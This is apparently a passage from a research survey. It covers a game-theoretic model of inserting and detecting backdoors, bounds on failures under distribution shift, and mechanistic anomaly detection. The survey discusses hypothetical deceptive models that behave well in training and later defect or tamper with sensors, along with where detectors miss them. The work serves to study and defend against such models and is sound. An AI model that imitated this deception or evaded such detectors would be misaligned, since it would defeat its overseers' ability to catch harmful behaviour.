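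The game uses a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that take a string of $n$ bits and return 0 or 1. It proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
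4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh input from $D$, or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw labelled examples from $D$, but doesn't have the other function for comparison. Guessing wins half the time. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

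The attacker chooses $D$ but can no longer win by putting all the probability on one input. That input would have to be the trigger, and changing the answer there would change it on 100% of $D$, which the rules forbid. The attacker also has to work with a randomly chosen trigger, because inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

The order of the moves matters for the same reason. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every function that returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, and let $D$ be uniform. If the attacker could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$, they could choose an $f$ that returns 1 only on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that returns 1 only on some other random input. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, the accompanying input would be random and unrelated to the one where the function returns 1, so the defender could do no better than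 guess. Requiring the attacker to choose $f$ before seeing $x^*$ prevents this.

#### What an unlimited defender can do

The answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a standard measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the size $d$ of the largest set of inputs that the functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. For example, functions that return 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 below it have VC dimension 1. They can label a single number either way, but they can never label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.

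Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computation, the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" as $d$ grows. The defender can therefore be almost certain of winning only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

To see why the defender can't do better, take $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and let $D$ be uniform over them. If $f$ is a random labelling, changing its answer on the trigger gives an equally plausible labelling. The change affects a fraction $1/d$ of the inputs, and the other labels contain no information about which answer was original.

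For smaller $\varepsilon$, the defender can try to predict what the original function would have answered. The strategy draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples from the function it received, few enough that they probably miss every altered input. A learning algorithm uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's own answer. With enough repetitions, the defender loses at most about $15d\varepsilon$ of the time. If $d$ is a million and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, that is 1.5%. (Averaging the answers of other functions close to the one received works nearly as well.)

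Rarer changes are easier to detect in this game. The defender already has the suspicious input, so rarity doesn't make it harder to find, as it would with sampling. A function that changes its answer on very few inputs must also be unusual within its class, and a more typical function's predictions will tend to expose it.

#### What an efficient defender can do

The general strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time when $\varepsilon$ is suitably small. If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, an efficient defender exists, because the defender can use that algorithm in the same voting strategy. But some classes are efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult a shared random function. In the simplest example,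 the functions all differ so much from one another that the attacker has no valid change to make, but the result also holds for a modified class in which a valid change always exists.

For general circuits of polynomial size, an attacker can defeat every polynomial-time defender under two cryptographic assumptions, even when $D$ is uniform and the altered function differs on only one of the $2^n$ inputs. The assumptions are that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be efficiently scrambled so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The defender then has at most a negligible advantage over guessing, although with unlimited time it would almost always win. Since $D$ is uniform, the difficulty comes entirely from the scrambled program.

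Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. Under the uniform distribution, a leaf at depth 30 receives only one input in $2^{30}$, or about a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches any leaf that deep. If an attacker changes the answer on only a tiny fraction of inputs, each of those inputs must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original, so it probably reaches one in the altered tree. The defender therefore only needs to follow the input through the tree once and reject it if the leaf is too deep.

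Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses how the function arrived at its answer and doesn't run the function on any other input. The defence also depends on $D$. If the inputs nearly always have the same first 30 bits, a leaf at depth 30 might receive most of them, and the same check would reject ordinary inputs. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods could work for other distributions. Boolean formulas need a more sophisticated method. Thomas Read found an altered formula that differs from the original on one input, even though under the uniform distribution each of its gates receives every possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. Checking whether the trigger causes an unusual combination at some gate would therefore miss the trigger, unless the defender first rewrote the formula.

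The game is meant as an analogy for a model that cooperates during training and defects later. $D$ is the training distribution, $f$ is a cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and $x^*$ is an input on which it defects. The game picks the trigger at random, but a deceptive model's trigger would come from its architecture and training, and it might be the kind of input that makes defence hardest. Christiano and colleagues also distrust the voting strategy for this purpose because it relies on learning, and a similar learning process may have produced the deception. They have more hope for a mechanistic defence that detects when the model is working out whether it is still in training. They also suggest studying versions of the game that give the defender the full training history, which a developer would have.

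## What happens to an explanation when the distribution shifts

A developer usually works out an explanation on one distribution and relies on it under another. This distribution shift can raise the rate of a failure that the explanation describes correctly, and it can also introduce inputs that the explanation doesn't describe at all. If the developer knows how much more likely the shift makes each input, there is a simple bound on the damage in both cases.

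### How much likelier a failure can become

Call the old distribution $D$ and the new one $D'$. The density ratio $w(x)=D'(x)/D(x)$ is how many times likelier an input $x$ is under the new distribution than under the old one. Suppose it is at most $R$ for every input. Then for any event $A$, such as the arrival of an input that leads to a catastrophe,

$$\Pr_{D'}[A]=\sum_{x\in A} w(x)\,D(x)\;\le\; R\sum_{x\in A}D(x)=R\,\Pr_D[A].$$

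No event's probability can rise more than $R$-fold, whatever the model does.

$R$ can be very large even when the shift looks small. Let the input be 100 independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.5, and let the shift raise that probability to 0.6. The string of 100 ones becomes $1.2^{100}$ times as likely, so $R=1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million. Suppose the model fails whenever at least 80 of the bits are 1. The failure rate rises about 29,000-fold, from $5.6\times10^{-10}$ to $1.6\times10^{-5}$. Over a billion requests, the expected number of failures goes from about 0.6 to 16,000. A developer who had tested the model on a billion inputs from the old distribution would more likely than not have seen no failures.

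In this example, the bound allows a failure rate of up to 0.046, almost 3,000 times the true rate. It is loose because $R$ comes from a string that almost never occurs. A string with 80 ones becomes about 25,000 times likelier, and a string with 60 ones, which is typical after the shift, only about 7.5 times. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives another bound, which uses the average of the squared ratio instead of its maximum:

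$$\Pr_{D'}[A]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[w(x)^2]\;\Pr_D[A]}.$$

For these bits the average is $1.04^{100}$, or about 50, so the failure rate is at most $1.7\times10^{-4}$, which is ten times the true rate. The size of the shift determines which bound is tighter.

| Chance that a bit is 1 | $R$ | True failure rate | Bound from $R$ | Bound from the squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no shift) | 1 | $5.6\times10^{-10}$ | $5.6\times10^{-10}$ | $2.4\times10^{-5}$ |
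| 0.55 | 14,000 | $1.5\times10^{-7}$ | $7.7\times10^{-6}$ | $3.9\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.6 | 83 million | $1.6\times10^{-5}$ | 0.046 | $1.7\times10^{-4}$ |
| 0.7 | $4.1\times10^{14}$ | 0.016 | none | 0.039 |

In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton explains that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimates far below one in a billion mainly because a tiny probability can rise a great deal under distribution shift, so the real concern is worst-case behaviour. If $R$ is 83 million and the developer wants a failure rate of at most one in a million after the shift, the bound requires a rate of at most $1.2\times10^{-14}$ before it.

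Real inputs are much longer than 100 bits. If a shift makes some tokens 1% more likely at every position of a 10,000-token prompt, $R$ can reach $1.01^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{43}$. An estimate tiny enough to stay small after being multiplied by $R$ would mean little, because the chance that the explanation has overlooked some connection would be far larger than the estimate.

A developer can keep $R$ small by making $D$ broad. Suppose $D$ is an equal mixture of 20 forecasts of next year's traffic. $D$ then gives every input at least a twentieth of the probability that any one forecast gives it, so $R$ is at most 20 whichever forecast turns out to be right. This only works if the real traffic is close to one of the forecasts or a mixture of them.

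The bound is vacuous if the new distribution includes inputs that had probability zero under the old one, because no finite $R$ exists. If $D$ is a finite list of training examples, almost every new input had probability zero. A model that can distinguish tests from real use could fail only on such inputs. For the model that waits for the year 2032, Hilton suggests writing newspaper articles with random details, such as the president's name, in the hope that some combination would convince the model that the year has come. If there are five such details and one value in a thousand is convincing for each, a convincing article has probability $10^{-15}$. Nobody would sample one, but an accurate estimate could account for it. When an audience member asked why a probability on an ordinary distribution should tell us about an adversarial one, Hilton replied that any form of adversarial training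 needs somebody to think of plausible situations. He wasn't sure that this was a good answer.

### New weights or new behaviour

Many explanations sort inputs into cases and give a failure rate for each. If case $k$ has probability $D(k)$ and failure rate $r_k$, the overall rate is

$$\sum_k D(k)\,r_k.$$

Suppose a coding agent assumes that every two-digit year belongs to the present century, and this mistake corrupts a record in 1% of the files that contain such years. If one training file in 10,000 contains them, the mistake corrupts a record in one file in a million. At a bank with old archives, where one file in five contains them, the rate is one in 500. The explanation is as true as before, and only the weight $D(k)$ has changed. If the 1% rate also holds for the bank's files, the developer can correct the forecast by scanning those files for two-digit years, without studying the agent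 again.

Suppose the bank opens a branch in Japan, where some files give years counted from the start of an emperor's reign. If the training data contained no such dates, the explanation has no case for them and no value of $r_k$ to reweight. It may still produce a number, but that number can be badly wrong, just as the quadratic fitted to a ReLU unit was badly wrong after the mean moved to −3.

The density ratio $R$ also limits this kind of failure. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction $\delta$ of inputs from $D$, it is wrong on at most a fraction $R\delta$ of inputs from $D'$. But for an explanation that is right on 99.9% of inputs from $D$, this bound reaches 100% when $R$ is 1,000, so it no longer guarantees anything.

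### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed early on that an explanation can match a network on familiar inputs but not on new ones. They trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the part of the network that determines which earlier bracket to attend to, keeping only the main directions in which its activations varied over 1,000 training strings.

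With just four dimensions left, the simplified model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of new strings whose nesting pattern had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated what the network had learned.

An eight-dimensional simplification of the network reproduced the original's mistakes at familiar depths but not beyond depth ten. Friedman and colleagues suggest that it kept coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost the finer ones that the network needed for unfamiliar strings. They also simplified the network without using any data, by making it put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original except on deeper strings, where it did slightly better and so made the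 network look more capable than it was.

They repeated the test on somewhat larger models that predicted the next character of Java code, simplifying one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) at a time. For words that had already appeared in the same function, simplifying one head, which seemed to copy earlier text, cut agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other programming languages. Agreement did not clearly drop on Java code with deeper nesting than the models had seen. A shift therefore seems to matter when it makes the network depend on something that the simplification removed. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but it can still remove features that matter for new inputs if they account for very little of the variation in the data.

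A circuit's low score on new inputs doesn't have to come from the shift. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes scores for GPT-2 circuits that were found on one version of a task, identifying who receives an object, and then tested on other versions. With one search method, the circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences about three people, where higher is better. But some versions of the task are harder for this method. The circuit found on the three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85, and the circuit found on sentences with filler scored 0.33 on the plain two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences.

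The usual test of a circuit also causes a distribution shift, because replacing the other components' outputs gives the circuit internal values that it might never receive in the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* gives this as one reason why a circuit with a better score can be worse at reproducing the model's normal behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large set of features with only a few active at once, appear to have a similar weakness. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites reports that these features do worse than simpler baselines on tasks outside the original distribution. Proposed remedies include retraining on the new data and giving more weight to rare examples. Retraining requires a sample of the new inputs, and extra weight can't help with inputs that the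 old data lacked.

### What learning theory can promise

Learning theorists study classifiers that are trained on labelled examples from $D$ and then have to label inputs from $D'$. An explanation is in a similar position if we take the "label" to be what the network does. Unlike in the classifier setting, a developer can get the label for any given input by running the network. The theory is most relevant when labels take a long time to compute, as they do with a slow catastrophe detector.

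Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, describe the standard approach, known as domain adaptation, which bounds the error on $D'$ by adding a distance between the distributions. In the version that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, a classifier $h$ from a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\text{err}_{D'}(h)\le \text{err}_D(h)+d(D,D')+\lambda.$$

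The distance $d(D,D')$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees under $D$ and under $D'$. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of errors on $D$ and $D'$ that a single classifier $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. The proof uses the fact that if $h$ is wrong on a new input, either $f$ is wrong there too or $h$ and $f$ disagree. They disagree on at most a fraction $\text{err}_D(h)+\text{err}_D(f)$ of the old inputs, and therefore on at most that fraction plus $d(D,D')$ of the new ones. Adding the error of $f$ on the new inputs gives the bound.

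This bound can be useful even when the density ratio is infinite. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the correct label is 1 above some unknown threshold and 0 below it. If $D$ is uniform over the even numbers and $D'$ over the odd ones, they share no inputs, so $R$ is infinite. But two threshold rules disagree only on a run of consecutive numbers, and the counts of odd and even numbers in any such run differ by at most one. The distance is therefore 1/500, and the error can rise by at most 0.2 percentage points.

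The bound depends on the assumption that one threshold rule fits both groups. If the odd numbers followed the opposite rule, $\lambda$ would be about 1 and the bound would be useless, even though the unlabelled inputs would look the same. The bound also works poorly for rare failures, because it adds to the error instead of multiplying it. An extra 0.2 percentage points is far larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. Klivans and colleagues add that every known algorithm for computing the distance takes exponential time, even for simple classes such as half-spaces and decision trees.

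In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed letting the learner abstain. It receives labelled examples from $D$ and unlabelled inputs from $D'$, and returns a classifier and the set of inputs it will answer. Even if an adversary chooses $D'$, the learner is guaranteed to make few errors on the new inputs it answers and to abstain rarely on inputs from $D$. In the threshold example, a learner that has seen the label 0 at 480 and the label 1 at 520 can abstain between them and never be wrong elsewhere. If all the new inputs fall between 480 and 520, it abstains on all of them, which the guarantee allows. However, researchers believe that the known methods take more than polynomial time, even for rules that only require several conditions to hold at once.

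Klivans and colleagues let the learner accept or reject the whole new distribution. Their definition has two conditions, each of which must hold with high probability:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its error on $D'$ is at most a chosen $\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if $D'$ is the same as $D$, the learner accepts.

(When no classifier in the class fits both distributions perfectly, the guarantee also includes a multiple of $\lambda$. They prove that no learner of this type can avoid that.)

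Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of a few input variables and carry the same information as the cumulants in ARC's estimators. If the low-order moments of the new inputs are close to those of $D$, the learner fits a polynomial to the training labels and accepts. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so two polynomials that nearly agree on average under $D$ also nearly agree under $D'$. The method extends this to the true function by requiring that function to lie between two low-degree polynomials that are close together under $D$. Matching moments alone would not be enough, as in the earlier example of the ReLU unit whose input was always −1 or +1.

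With $d$ input variables and a uniform $D$, the method of Klivans and colleagues handles decision trees with $s$ leaves in time $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$. A different method handles half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin in time polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$. But certifying a classifier under shift can be much harder than learning it. For monotone functions, whose output never falls when an input bit changes from 0 to 1, ordinary learning takes time of roughly $2^{\sqrt d}$, but any learner that meets both conditions needs at least $2^{\Omega(d)}$.

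None of these classes resembles a trained transformer. The guarantee also concerns ordinary error rates, and certifying a failure rate of one in a billion without further assumptions would require on the order of a billion inputs from the new distribution, since a smaller sample would probably miss the inputs that cause failures. The learner may also reject a harmless shift, because completeness only guarantees acceptance when nothing has changed.

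### Asking whether the old explanation covers a new input

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require knowing anything about $D'$ in advance. The developer explains the model's behaviour on a trusted reference distribution, then flags any new input where that explanation does not account for the model's output. awestover cautions in *MAD Agenda* that this differs from detecting unusual inputs. The model may handle a question about a newly released film as it handles any other question about a film, and a request that looks ordinary might trigger a mechanism that has never operated before.

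The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. An AI system predicts what the cameras will see, and the aim is to distinguish cases where the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases where someone will tamper with the cameras to make it seem so. Both look the same on camera, so we have to tell them apart by the reason for the prediction.

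In an interview with Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu discusses how an explanation might be used to flag unusual inputs. Suppose a model checks every day whether it is day 50, and attacks people once it is. The training data stops at day 40, so the answer is always no during training, and any explanation of the model's good behaviour has to rely on that answer. On day 50 the answer changes, so the explanation no longer applies, and the developer can flag the input without knowing what the model is about to do.

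The same rule would flag a harmless model that met the year 2024 for the first time, if the reference data ended in 2023.

#### The choice of reference set

If new inputs come from the same distribution as the reference set, false alarms should be rare. With $N$ reference inputs, Xu puts the false-alarm rate at around $1/N$, because a mechanism that operated much more often would have appeared in the reference set. For a single mechanism that operates with probability $p$, the chance that it is absent from the reference set but operates on the next input is $p(1-p)^N$, which is at most about $0.37/N$. The total false-alarm rate can be much larger if there are many rare mechanisms.

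If an explanation treats any mechanism in the reference set as normal, a bigger reference set causes fewer false alarms but is more likely to include the behaviour the developer wants to catch. Suppose a model has 10,000 harmless mechanisms that each operate on one input in a million, and it also takes a harmful action, which nobody notices, on one input in ten million. A bigger reference set will tend to include more of the harmless mechanisms, but it is also more likely to include the harmful action, which the explanation would then treat as normal.

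| Reference inputs | False alarms per billion new inputs | Chance that the set includes the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 million | 1% |
| 1 million | 3.7 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 450 | 63% |
| 100 million | almost none | over 99.9% |

Xu assumes a reference set in which the model never misbehaves. Matolcsi doubts that a set varied enough to prevent constant false alarms would be free of misbehaviour, since a deceptive model might already have been doing small harmful things that nobody detected.

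The problem is harder when the inputs really are new, because whether the model is using a new mechanism then depends on how finely one separates mechanisms. Filan gives the example of a person who learns chess. Thinking about chess positions is new when described in detail, but at a more general level it is the same kind of reasoning as in any other game. At that general level, however, a model that has been waiting for a chance to take over is also using the same mechanism as before when it finally acts.

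Xu responds by letting the AI protect the diamond in any way, including ways nobody has seen before, and asking only whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, which is that it is there. He illustrates this with a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is present half the time in the reference data, so each sensor detects it half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would detect it at once a quarter of the time. They actually do so half the time, and an explanation has to include their common cause, the diamond.

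Suppose each sensor also gives a false reading 1% of the time, independently of the other. Both are wrong at once one time in 10,000, so an explanation that has to account for 99.9% of the behaviour can leave this case out. If the AI later tampers with both sensors, they agree because both readings are false. The explanation doesn't cover that case, so the detector flags it. If double errors had made up 1% of the reference data, the explanation would have had to include them, and the detector would treat the tampering as normal.

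#### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi does not believe anyone can draw this line reliably. In his example, a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down. The diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. He doubts that a detector would treat this as normal and still flag tampering with the cameras. His former colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases, but he thought an unfamiliar type of drill might trigger one.

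ARC's proposed fix relies on tampering being fragile. If one removes half the actions from an honest plan to protect the diamond, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras will still agree with one another. If one removes half of a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty vault. Contradictory pictures would therefore indicate tampering. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has several objections to it:

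- An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and half of that plan might either work completely or fail completely.
- A robber might also be tampering with the cameras. Removing half of an honest AI's defences would then leave some cameras hacked and others not, so the detector would flag the honest AI. ARC acknowledges that it has no solution to this.
- Nobody has shown how to remove part of an explanation instead of part of a plan, or why ARC's explanations would be especially suited to the task.

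He is also unsure that a deceptive model's betrayal would count as an anomaly. Such a model always does whatever will gain it the most power in the long run, which is why it behaved well during training and also why it attacks.

ARC often avoids arguing over what counts as an anomaly by working on a simpler problem. A trusted model gives the right answer but takes a very long time, a faster model learns to imitate it, and an anomaly is any input on which the two would disagree. However, Matolcsi doesn't see how to use the slow model. For example, a good chess program often picks the same move as a search of every possible continuation, but he can't imagine matching parts of the program to parts of the search.

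In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher speaking for himself conceded that nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He says many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while they try to understand why models achieve a low loss. awestover proposes concrete conjectures that would count as progress if proved or refuted.

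#### Experiments with detectors

Researchers can run experiments without first defining an anomaly if they create the anomaly themselves. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt named someone like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named someone like Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with unseen names. They used the same kind of score as *EvalDetectBench*, on which guessing would get 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

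On arithmetic, the best detectors scored between 0.98 and 1. Results on other subjects varied widely, and no detector worked on every model and task. For questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.91 on Mistral 7B and 0.49 on Llama 3.1 8B, although both models had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. The detectors did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, so they were responding to more than wrong answers, which is what a mechanistic detector should do.

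The reference set clearly affected detection. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt named Alice and every anomalous one named Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind, detection got worse or failed to improve on every task except one. The answers could also shift. In a set of science questions, over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false", and the detectors for Mistral averaged only 0.52. But detection on Mistral still worked for the population questions, which had a similar shift. Detectors that also used unlabelled test inputs did better, with a top average on Mistral of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for those that used only the reference set. A developer who has to catch the first harmful action in deployment doesn't have that advantage.

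*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much stronger results on backdoors. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the loss changes on a few trusted examples and on the new input. If the model handles the new input by the same mechanism as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models it scored at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor, even when an attacker had disguised the model's activations.

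Their explanation for this success also suggests when it might not continue. They argue that a hidden mechanism has to depend on changes to the weights that leave normal behaviour unchanged, because ordinary testing would otherwise have exposed it. This argument fits a backdoor that an attacker has added to a working model, but it fits Matolcsi's deceptive model much less well, because there the same planning produces both the good behaviour and the betrayal, and the losses might well rise and fall together.

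Keenan and colleagues also found that their method can detect images from outside the original distribution, which they count as preliminary evidence that it generalises. This could cause more false alarms for a developer whose users keep bringing new but harmless requests. But the unfamiliar images formed a separate group from the backdoored ones, so the method might eventually distinguish a new situation from a hidden mechanism.

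## Samplable distributions in complexity theory

In the 1980s, complexity theorists began to ask which computational problems are hard on typical inputs, so they had to decide which distributions define a typical input. Many settled on samplable distributions, and the same restriction might narrow the choice of $D$ for a model.

### Why each problem comes with a distribution

Complexity theory usually judges an algorithm by its slowest run on inputs of each length. An algorithm is efficient if that time is polynomial, meaning at most $n^c$ steps on $n$-bit inputs for some constant $c$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have efficient algorithms. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that an efficient algorithm can check. SAT, for example, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes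 the formula true. A proposed assignment is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP.

This would not make SAT hard on the inputs people encounter in practice. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly*, recall early hopes that a code would be safe if breaking it required solving an NP-complete problem. But the hard instances may be extremely rare, and researchers found algorithms that are fast on average for many NP-complete problems. A code based on one of these problems would be easy to break nearly every time.

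A simple version of Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm, needs about 25 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order, but about 500 billion if the items are already sorted. Li and Vitanyi (1992) point out in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that lists in real programs are often sorted or nearly sorted, so programmers tend to avoid the simple version.

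Average-case complexity studies distributional problems, each of which pairs a problem with a distribution over its instances. The same problem can be easy under one distribution and hard under another.

If we allow every distribution, however, the theory adds little to worst-case complexity. *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity* (Ben-David, Chor and colleagues, 1989) proves that if P ≠ NP, some NP problem has a distribution under which no algorithm is fast on average. The construction lists all algorithms, finds inputs on which the $i$-th one is wrong or very slow, and gives those inputs a share of the probability proportional to $1/i^2$. Every algorithm then does badly on its own share. Computing this distribution takes exponential time, because finding the failures requires running the algorithms on every input. Nobody would expect to meet such inputs by chance, so the theory needs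 a rule that excludes distributions like this and keeps realistic ones.

### Why the expected running time is a poor measure

The obvious definition of "fast on average" is that the mean running time over inputs of length $n$ is at most polynomial. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, gives a short example of what goes wrong. Suppose an algorithm takes $2^n$ steps on a $2^{-n}$ share of the inputs and $n$ steps on all the others. Its mean running time is about

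$$n + 2^n\cdot 2^{-n} = n+1.$$

If we square the running time on each input, the mean becomes about

$$n^2 + 2^{2n}\cdot 2^{-n} = n^2 + 2^n.$$

At $n=50$, the first mean is 51 and the second is over $10^{15}$.

Moving a program from a two-tape Turing machine to a single-tape one can square its running time, although both are standard mathematical models of a computer. Under the obvious definition of average-case efficiency, the same program could therefore be fast on average on one machine and exponentially slow on average on the other.

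Combining two efficient programs can cause the same problem. Ben-David and colleagues describe a program that takes $2^{n/2}$ steps on a $2^{-n/2}$ fraction of the inputs and $n^2$ steps on the rest, so its mean running time is about $n^2+1$. Whenever it runs for $t$ steps, it also calls a subroutine once, on a string of length $\sqrt t$. The subroutine runs in cubic time, so each call takes $t^{3/2}$ steps. On the rare slow inputs this is $2^{3n/4}$ steps, which makes the combined program's mean at least $2^{n/4}$, exponential in $n$.

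Levin, in *Average Case Complete Problems* (1986), a paper of two pages that founded the theory, avoids this by shrinking the running time before averaging it. Let $t(x)$ be the running time on input $x$ and $|x|$ the length of $x$. The algorithm is polynomial on average over $D$ if, for some constant $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\sum_x D(x)\,\frac{t(x)^{\varepsilon}}{|x|} < \infty.$$

Impagliazzo shows that the definition can equally well use a separate distribution $D_n$ for each length $n$ and require the mean of $t(x)^\varepsilon$ to grow at most linearly in $n$. In his example, $\varepsilon=1/2$ gives a mean of about $\sqrt n$. Squaring the running time and taking $\varepsilon=1/4$ gives the same mean. Choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ compensates for raising the time to any fixed power, so the definition no longer depends on the machine.

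The squared version of the example counts as polynomial on average under this definition, even though its ordinary mean is $2^n$, and anyone paying for the computing time would object. Impagliazzo answers that the definition is meant to measure how quickly instances become rare as they become harder, not the solver's expected running time. Suppose $\varepsilon=1/2$ and the mean of $\sqrt{t(x)}$ is at most $n$. Then the share of instances that take $T$ steps or more is at most $n/\sqrt T$. For $n=100$, at most one instance in 1,000 takes $10^{10}$ steps or more, and at most one in 10,000 takes $10^{12}$ or more. Someone searching for hard instances by random sampling must draw ten times as many to find one that is a hundred times harder.

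He also proves that the definition is equivalent to a more practical one. The solver specifies an acceptable failure rate $\delta$, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in $n/\delta$. It may answer "don't know" on at most a fraction $\delta$ of instances, but it must never be wrong. Goldreich suggests in *Average Case Complexity, Revisited* that "typical-case complexity" would be a better name for the subject, since the theory concerns performance on typical instances more than averages.

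A looser definition lets the algorithm give wrong answers on a small fraction of instances. In 1995, Impagliazzo did not know whether all of NP could be easy under this definition but not under the stricter one.

### Computable and samplable distributions

Levin restricted the theory to computable distributions. A distribution is computable in his sense if, with all possible inputs in a fixed order, an efficient algorithm can calculate the total probability of any input $x$ and everything before it. Subtracting the total for the previous input gives the probability of $x$ itself. The uniform distribution qualifies, as do many other simple ones.

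The cumulative probability can be used to compress inputs. If we lay the inputs end to end from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability, an input with probability 1/8 covers an interval of length 1/8. That interval contains a multiple of 1/8, which can be written with three binary digits. These digits identify the input even if it is a million bits long, and binary search recovers the input from them. In general, an input with probability $2^{-k}$ has a code of about $k$ bits.

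Levin used this restriction to find a problem that is as hard on average as any other in his class. In the Tiling problem, one is given a set of permitted tiles and the start of the first row, and must decide whether an $n\times n$ square can be filled so that the letters match wherever two tiles meet. To generate a random instance, one chooses the starting tiles in order, each with equal probability from those that fit the one before. Levin proved that if this problem has an algorithm that is polynomial on average, then so does every NP problem with every computable distribution.

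A proof like this needs a reduction, which translates instances of any other problem into Tiling. The usual reductions for NP-completeness may translate common instances into extremely rare ones, so an algorithm that was fast on typical Tiling instances could be slow on all the translated ones. Levin therefore required domination, which means that if the translation produces an instance $y$ with probability $q$, the new distribution must give $y$ a probability of at least $q/|y|^c$ for some constant $c$. The compression makes this possible because it gives likely instances short codes, and when all strings of the same length are equally likely, a particular short string is much more likely than a particular long one.

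Ben-David and colleagues thought Levin's restriction might exclude too much, so they introduced samplable distributions. A distribution is samplable if some randomized algorithm outputs each $x$ with the right probability, in time polynomial in the length of $x$. Every computable distribution is samplable. A sampler can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and use binary search on the cumulative probabilities to find the input whose interval contains it.

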